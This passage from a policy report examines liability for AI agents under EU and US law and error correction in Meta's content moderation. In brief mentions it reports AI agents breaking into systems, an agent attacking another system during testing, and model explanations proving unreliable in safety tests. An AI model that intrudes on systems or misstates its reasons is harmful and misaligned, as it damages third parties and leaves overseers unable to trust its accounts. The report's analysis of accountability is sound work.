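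The directive also helps victims who cannot see inside a system. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the defendant refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or a causal link once the victim shows that it is likely. The defendant may try to rebut either presumption. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover everything from any one of them, and a contract cannot remove that right.

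But only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of personal data files. The clinic company could not use the directive to recover the cost of its expired kits. The patient whose records went to a translation service would probably have to rely on data protection law, because the data was leaked but not destroyed.

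The same gap affects people who lose money through an AI agent. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes clients bear losses caused by its AI agent, and notes that the directive covers harm to people but not lost money. Clients may still have a claim under other national laws, but they would usually have to prove fault or a breach of contract.

A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault easier to prove by letting courts presume a causal link in some claims and order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued over whether to bring such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Socialist and Green members supported doing so,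 but Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook.

### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act mostly sets out what companies must do before and after a harm, and does not itself give victims a right to compensation. It divides duties between providers, who develop a system or sell it under their name, and deployers, who use it in their work. For high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, the provider must manage risks and design the system so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months. A deployer that substantially modifies such a system takes on a provider's duties. Suppliers of components must agree in writing to give the provider the information it needs, with an exception for some free and open-source components.

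Providers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning about them. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Deployers must tell the provider when they identify an incident, but this does not help if nobody recognises the warnings, as happened at Knight Capital.

Most of these duties are not yet in force. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a new regulation has postponed the main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. The incident-reporting rule above applies to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect until then. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must already report serious incidents under a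 separate rule. According to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission and national authorities began enforcement on 2 August 2026, when new transparency rules also took effect. Stanciuc reports that the Commission is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over break-ins by their agents.

The delay also weakens the Product Liability Directive. Under the directive, a court must presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the damage in question. Until the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, a victim cannot rely on a breach of them to establish this presumption.

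The directive also leaves a gap for harm during testing. A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that it neither put the product on the market nor put it into service. A developer whose unreleased agent attacked somebody else's system during an internal test would have a good chance of using this defence. Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents have intensified the debate about this kind of harm. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, wants a liability law that covers testing and development.

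### The law in the United States

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not itself make the defendant liable, and it still allows evidence that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault. It turns Medsker and Virmani's objection to blaming "autonomous" systems into a rule of procedure, but does not determine which of the people involved is responsible.

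Srinivasan argues that this choice becomes very difficult when agents from several firms work together. Suppose one company's agent selects a second company's agent, which calls a third company's. Product liability law has rules for makers of components, but they depend on someone having chosen the components in advance. An employer is liable for what its employees do at work because it authorised the work, but nobody authorised this combination of agents. A court could hold all three companies liable together, but to divide the loss between them it would still need a record of what passed between the agents.

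Courts have so far dealt with simpler cases. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about a discount, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes two US cases that may matter more for agents:

- **Workday.** A court let job applicants pursue discrimination claims against Workday, a software company, on the theory that its screening tool had acted as an agent of the employers who used it. The supplier could therefore be directly liable as well as the employers. This allowed the claims to proceed but did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.
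- **Perplexity.** In March 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked Perplexity's shopping agent from logging in to customers' Amazon accounts. The customers had given permission, but Amazon had not. By June, the case was before an appeals court.

The Perplexity order concerns access and does not decide who pays for harm, but it affects accountability. If the order stands, a website could refuse agents whose operators it can't identify. It could also refuse a competitor's agent for commercial reasons, even if the agent has done nothing wrong.

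### Developers or deployers

People who want developers to pay argue that developers know most about how a model behaves and can correct a fault for every customer at once. Van Sparrentak compares AI to an exploding phone charger, which everyone would expect the manufacturer to pay for. Rossini also sees the remaining gaps in liability as especially serious for model developers (*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, published on the law and policy site Just Security, December 2026). Deployers often cannot inspect the model they rent, and a small clinic could not pay for a large accident.

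The argument for making deployers pay is that they decide what an agent is for, which tools it can use and how closely anyone watches it. A developer cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model, and if it had to insure against all of them, it might raise prices for careful customers or stop serving risky but valuable fields such as medicine. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal that leans towards making deployers responsible. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center compare AI systems to dogs, whose owners must answer for them. New York City's chatbot for businesses wrongly told them they could take a share of workers' tips. Under this approach, the organisations behind the chatbot would have to correct the advice and compensate anyone harmed.

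The comparison works less well for a dangerous system that nobody controls. The proposal likens such a system to a wolf, which has no owner to sue. A rule that relies on owners therefore needs some way to stop agents from becoming ownerless, such as requiring identifiers or making whoever released the agent liable.

Each side is right about only some precautions, because the developer alone can change how a model was trained and the deployer alone can decide whether its purchasing agent needs a spending limit. In the AI Security Institute's July 2026 test, a change by either the institute or Anthropic could probably have prevented the attack. If one of them had borne the whole loss, the other would have had little financial reason to improve. An equal split could have left both with too little reason, as with the two firms.

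Srinivasan suggests, as one option, presuming that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it can show otherwise. This gives the victim one party to sue at the outset, and gives that party a reason to keep the records that would shift the loss to someone else. But the developer may not be the company that deployed the agent. In its second incident, the clinic company chose to let the messaging agent pick add-ons from other firms, so the presumption should probably fall on the clinic company. The company could then recover part of the loss from the developer or the add-on's maker if either had failed to take a precaution that no one else could have taken.

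Companies can agree on such a division in their contracts, and many already negotiate over it. But as PYMNTS notes, these agreements do not bind consumers or regulators. A contract between the clinic company and the add-on's maker could decide which of them ultimately bears the loss, but it could not require the patient to find out which one was at fault before making a claim.

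## Correcting errors in content moderation

When a platform deletes posts by mistake, most of the people affected have lost too little to sue over and want their posts back. Almost anyone can restore a deleted passage on Wikipedia, but only Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, can restore a post on either. Even when Meta restores a post, whatever caused the mistake may go on deleting other people's posts.

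### The path of one post

Suppose the clinic company posts an Instagram photograph that shows how to check for breast lumps. Meta's rules prohibit most nudity but make an exception for breast cancer awareness. The post could pass through seven steps, and an error can occur at any of them.

| Step | Who decides | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | Meta's policy staff | The rule leaves out an exception or states it vaguely |
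| Image matching | Software, following a reviewer's earlier decision about the same image | The earlier decision was wrong |
| Classifier | A machine-learning model, with a threshold that engineers set | The model detects a nipple but misses the words about cancer |
| First human review | Often a contractor's employee | The reviewer is rushed or misunderstands the context |
| Escalation | Specialist staff at Meta | The hard case never reaches them |
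| Appeal | Another reviewer, or software | Nobody reads the appeal, or the reviewer finds a new reason to uphold the removal |
| Outside review | The Oversight Board or a dispute body | It hears few cases and may correct only one post |

Few posts go through all seven. Automatic screening does the vast majority of moderation, as the legal scholar Kate Klonick notes in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023).

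Errors can also leave a harmful post up. The Oversight Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) describes an AI-generated image of an Indian woman that a user reported to Instagram as pornography. Software closed the report after 48 hours without anyone reviewing it, then closed the user's appeal. Meta removed the image only after the user took the case to the Board.

### A cartoon in the wrong bank

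Meta keeps lists of images, called banks, that its software should act on. When reviewers add an image to a bank, the software computes the image's hash, or fingerprint, and compares it with those of other images. It can check new uploads or existing posts. The software then applies the reviewers' decision to every match, even if the decision was wrong.

The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) is the clearest published account of such a mistake. Meta set up the Board in 2020 to hear appeals. Its rulings on individual posts bind the company, but its wider recommendations do not.

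In September 2020, after a police killing set off protests in Colombia, a Facebook user posted a cartoon version of the national police crest that showed three officers beating someone on the ground. The cartoon broke no rule, but a reviewer mistakenly added it to an image bank for criminal organisations. In January 2022, the software matched the post to the bank and removed it.

Meta told the Board that two reviewers had to agree before an image entered this kind of bank. If Meta followed that procedure, both reviewers made the same mistake. People with the same training and instructions can easily do that, so a second reviewer is a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

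The user appealed, and Meta upheld the removal but now said the cartoon broke its rule against inciting violence. It later accepted that both decisions were wrong. The software had also removed identical images that other people had posted. Users appealed 215 of these removals and won 210, yet the image stayed in the bank.

Each of the 210 successful appeals worked as intended. A reviewer looked at one post, found nothing wrong with it and restored it. But that decision did not change the bank, and the users who won had no reason to take the matter further. The Board heard about the cartoon from one of the few users who lost. If Meta's reviewers had decided every appeal correctly, the mistake might have stayed hidden for longer.

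The number of successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers at around the time of the removal. A month later the image was still in the bank, and the Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the people who re-examine images. Like the emails that Knight Capital's staff didn't read, the alert reached people who did not act on it. Meta corrected the bank, reversed the remaining removals and lifted the related penalties on users' accounts only after the Board selected the case.

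The Board was a fairly effective forum in Bovens's sense. It asked 26 questions, and Meta answered 24 fully. One of the two partial answers concerned the banks' error rates. Meta also barred the Board from publishing the total number of removals, so the public knows how many people appealed but not how many had a post removed and didn't appeal.

### What Meta changed

The Board recommended that Meta re-examine any banked image whose removals users often appeal successfully, set a time limit for removing wrong entries from the banks, and publish the banks' error rates under each policy.

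In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, Meta accepted the first recommendation in part, explaining that no single team ran all the banks. It expected more teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses a banked image after a small number of successful appeals if a large enough share of appeals succeed. Reviewers then check the image again. If it breaks no rule, they can move it to an "ignore" bank, which stops the software from removing it in future.

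Meta did not give the thresholds. Suppose the breaker trips once there have been at least ten appeals and 80% have succeeded. In the cartoon's case, it would have tripped by the 25th appeal, even if all five unsuccessful appeals had come first. It would also be hard to abuse. A crowd that wanted a terrorist video back online could not trip it just by filing many appeals, because reviewers would have to grant 80% of them.

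On time limits, Meta said that some teams already removed heavily appealed images from banks within 48 hours, but that standards would still differ between banks. It refused to publish error rates in the form the Board wanted, arguing that figures for individual banks would mislead because a later step may correct an earlier error. Later steps did correct the error for 210 of the cartoon posts, but they did not correct the bank itself, which is what the error rate would have described.

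### A removal without a human decision

A person put the cartoon in the bank, and software repeated that decision. In one of the Board's first cases, software made the decision itself. A Brazilian user posted eight images on Instagram as part of a breast cancer awareness campaign, and several showed breasts and symptoms of the disease. An automated system removed the post for nudity, although the policy had an exception for breast cancer awareness.

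According to Engadget's *Facebook's oversight board's first judgments overturn four moderation decisions*, after the Board selected the case, Facebook restored the post its software had wrongly removed and asked the Board to dismiss the case. The Board refused and criticised a "lack of proper human oversight". Dismissal would have left the user no worse off, but nobody outside the company would have asked why the software made the mistake.

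The Oversight Board recommended that the company tell users when software has made a decision, let them appeal to a person in certain cases, and get its software to recognise text placed over an image. According to the Board's *Breast Self Exam* (2024), it had also called for an internal audit of "a statistically representative sample" of automated removals, to reverse mistakes and learn from them.

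A classifier is harder to correct than an image bank. Deleting the cartoon's entry from the bank would have stopped every removal of it, but a classifier has no single entry for breast cancer posts that engineers could delete. They have to retrain it, add a filter or change its threshold, and any of these may cause new errors elsewhere. Meta's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content Bundle* (2025) reports the Board's decisions, about four years after the first ruling, on fifteen more awareness posts that Meta had wrongly removed. The posts included drawings, pictures of mastectomy scars and personal stories. Better text recognition would have helped with some posts of this kind, but probably not all.

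### How many errors nobody sees

Meta began publishing an overall measure of its mistakes in 2025. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), about 91% of its enforcement on Facebook and 92% on Instagram was correct at the end of the first half of 2026.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) presents the mistakes more favorably. Of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content people produced that quarter, the company removed less than 1% in total and less than 0.1% by mistake. As with ClueBot NG's two error rates, the denominators differ, since the 0.1% is a share of all content and the 9% is a share of removals.

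Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* that Meta counted more than 36.5 million mistaken removals on Facebook alone for the same quarter.

Mistaken removals per day = 36,500,000 ÷ 92 days ≈ 400,000

If the error rate was already 9% then, Facebook was removing about 4.4 million posts a day. The next table shows how many of the 400,000 daily mistakes appeals could correct. The share of users who appeal and the 80% success rate are both assumptions.

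| Share of mistaken removals that users appeal | Appeals | Posts restored | Mistakes that no appeal brings to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,000 | 3,200 | 396,000 |
| 5% | 20,000 | 16,000 | 380,000 |
| 20% | 80,000 | 64,000 | 320,000 |

Even if one user in five appealed, four-fifths of the mistakes would go unexamined. More accurate reviewers would help little, because at a 5% appeal rate even a perfect appeals process would restore only 4,000 more posts a day. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, the company also restores posts when it finds problems itself, so some users who don't appeal will get their posts back. For instance, when the company corrects an entry in its image bank, it can restore every copy of that image, whether or not anybody appealed.

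The 9% is an estimate. Meta has people label a sample of its decisions, sometimes with a second person to check and a third to break ties. It acknowledges that these labellers make mistakes and that the measure covers most but not all of its enforcement. The labels also follow Meta's reading of its rules. If the labellers had shared the misunderstanding that put the cartoon in the bank, they would have counted its removal as correct.

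An average also doesn't show where the mistakes are. A bank that is wrong every time would hardly change an average over millions of removals a day. This is a good reason to want the separate error rates that Meta declined to publish.

### What EU law gives users

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform that removes a post must tell the user why and whether it used automation. It must also send a copy of that statement, without personal details, to a public database. The user can challenge the removal by complaining to the platform free of charge, and can then take the dispute to an independent body.

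People can use these rights only if they can find them. In October 2025, the European Commission provisionally concluded that Meta might be breaking the rules on reporting and complaints. On 30 November 2026, it made a set of promises from the company legally binding. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that users will reach the tool for reporting illegal content within two clicks, down from 11 to 20. Meta avoided a possible fine by making the promises and has four months to comply. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, calls the improvements superficial and points out that they do not solve the problem of wrongly suspended accounts.

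The public database makes removals visible in bulk, but the platforms write the entries, and an entry can be accurate in every field and still describe a mistake. If the database had existed in January 2022, each removal of the cartoon would have appeared as an automated decision under the rule on dangerous organisations. A researcher could not have told from these accurate entries that the rule didn't apply. The law also doesn't require an entry to identify the banked image that caused the removal, so the researcher could not have seen that hundreds of entries had one cause. Keller (2022), in *The DSA's Industrial Model for Content Moderation*, was sceptical of the approach before the law was final. She compared it to Borges's story about a map as large as the territory, because it seemed to assume that enough procedure could make messy human behaviour calculable.

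Eleven certified bodies now hear disputes between users and platforms. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, explain that all are currently free for users and that the platform pays whether it wins or loses. Supporters had hoped the cost of outside review would encourage platforms to make better decisions, but Sullivan and colleagues argue that the fees reward quantity instead. A body that earns a fee for each case has a reason to take many and decide them quickly. If a platform pays the same fee whether its decision was right or wrong, it has a reason to avoid disputes even when doing so doesn't reduce its mistakes.

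The DSA also has rules for whole systems. Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act* that services used each month by at least 10% of the EU's population face extra duties, which the Commission enforces. In August 2026 it added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list of these services. Each year, every company on the list must assess the risks its services create, and outside auditors must examine its safeguards. The resulting reports are long and legalistic. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) describe an AI search tool their publication built to help people read them.

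### Correcting posts or correcting the system

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek (2022) argues in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* that lawmakers have put too much effort into individual complaints. In her view, regulators picture moderation as a kind of court, in which officials apply rules to one post at a time and users need better procedural rights. The most important decisions come earlier, when a company designs its software, sets its thresholds and chooses which kinds of error it prefers. During the pandemic, for example, Facebook banned advertisements for masks and ended up removing posts by volunteers who were sewing them. A looser rule would have let more sellers of counterfeit masks through. Hearing the volunteers' appeals one by one would not settle which error was worse.

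In an interview that Hendrix (2022) published as *The Sunday Show*, Douek also argued that a company that learns only from appeals will learn mostly about posts it wrongly removed. The Oversight Board had received 20 times as many appeals from people whose own posts had been removed as from people who wanted someone else's post removed. People care more about their own posts, so this ratio doesn't measure how often Facebook makes each kind of mistake. Douek called individual errors a possible "canary in the coal mine" but doubted that correcting them would make a platform accountable.

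Klonick agrees that individual decisions often come too late and offer users too little, but rejects having to choose between old and new approaches, because individual procedures are part of the system and must work for anyone to understand the whole. Klonick also doubts that Douek's remedies, which include yearly moderation plans, compliance reports and audits, would avoid being criticized as theatre, since companies can perform for auditors as well as for users. Klonick worries most about giving a government agency power to judge the "quality" of moderation, because the agency could end up controlling speech where the public sees least.

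If an auditor checked a random 1,000 of Facebook's 4.4 million daily removals and the error rate were 9%, the auditor would find about 90 mistakes and could estimate the rate to within about two percentage points. The auditor would learn far less about the error rate from 20,000 appeals, because the people who appeal are not a random sample.

Suppose that one wrong bank entry removed 1,000 posts that day. The auditor's sample would have only about a one-in-five chance of including any of them, and one that was included would look like any other mistake. But if 5% of the affected users appealed, Meta would receive 50 complaints about the same image within a day or so. Appeals are therefore good at exposing a single fault that produces many identical errors, provided somebody groups the errors by cause. When a classifier misjudges many different pictures, its errors are harder to group, and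 an audit is more likely than appeals to reveal the pattern.

Douek is right that restoring 210 posts did not improve Meta's system. But those appeals provided the evidence that something was wrong with the bank, and the engineers would not have received the alert they neglected if users had no right to appeal. An audit also restores nothing to people outside its sample. Someone who has lost an account with ten years of family photographs needs a person to look at that account, however accurate the company's decisions are on average.

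### When an AI system replaces the reviewer

Contractors' employees have long done much of the human review, but Meta now plans to rely on them less. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce more advanced AI systems over the next few years, wherever they consistently outperformed its existing methods. In early tests, the systems found twice as much sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

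Meta has moved content review to AI quickly. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI was already doing half of the company's content review in June. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) says that Meta wants AI to handle more than 90% of the review workload by the end of the year, but only for specific formats. That is a smaller change than replacing 90% of the staff.

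A company that uses contractors to moderate content can blame a mistake on another firm's employee. It is harder to shift the blame when the company has chosen the model, written its instructions and decided when to rely on it. In this respect, replacing contractors with a model makes it clearer who must answer for a decision.

It is not always clear who can explain a moderation decision. A human reviewer can say which rule they applied and what they thought the picture showed, if they remember it among thousands of others. An AI model can produce an explanation for every post, and Meta's new support assistant is meant to help users understand why their content was removed. But a model's stated reasons can be unreliable, as they were in the AI Security Institute's tests. Rerunning the decision with a change, such as a different caption, would reveal more, but only the company can do that,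 and only if it has recorded the model version and the instructions that applied at the time.

A tired reviewer makes scattered mistakes, but a model that misreads one kind of picture will tend to misread it everywhere, much like a bad entry in an image-matching bank. If the same model reviews the appeal, it will probably repeat the error. Meta says people will keep a key role in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts, but does not promise the same for ordinary posts. In the EU, the DSA forbids platforms from deciding complaints by automated means alone.

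Small groups of users could be worse off even if the average improves. *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* (2026), by APC, a network of civil society groups, warns that cuts to Meta's safety teams will hurt people in politically unstable countries most. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. But covering a language does not guarantee accuracy in it, and error rates for each language could settle the disagreement where a global rate cannot.

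### When a correction is complete

The correction of a moderation error is complete only when it reaches the component that made the error. Restoring a wrongly removed post is the first step, and often the only one the user can see.

| What was at fault | What has to change | What else to check |
|---|---|---|
| The policy | The wording of the rule or its exceptions | Earlier removals under the old wording |
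| A bank entry | The entry, with the image moved to an "ignore" bank | Every copy the software removed, and any penalties on the accounts |
| A classifier | Its training, filters or threshold | Whether it now makes different mistakes |
| A reviewer | The guidance, training or time that reviewers get | The same reviewer's other recent decisions |
| The appeal process | Whatever let the appeal fail | Other appeals that software closed unread |

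The last column matters because repairing a component prevents new errors but doesn't undo old ones. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug that more than doubled the number of mistaken removals for a very brief period in late 2025. If Facebook usually removes 400,000 posts a day by mistake, each day of doubled errors would have removed another 400,000, and fixing the bug would not have restored them.

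Every bank should also have a named person responsible for corrections, who receives its alerts, can delete an entry and must act within a fixed time. An inquiry can then compare the date the alert arrived with the date the entry was deleted. In the cartoon's case, those dates would have been at least a month apart.

Some corrections have to reach other companies. CDT (2022), a digital rights group, pointed out in a comment on the cartoon case that Meta and several other companies share a database of hashes for finding terrorist material. The cartoon probably did not qualify for it. But if a company added a picture to a shared database by mistake, it could remove the picture from its own bank and restore every post, and the other companies would still delete the picture until somebody told them to stop.
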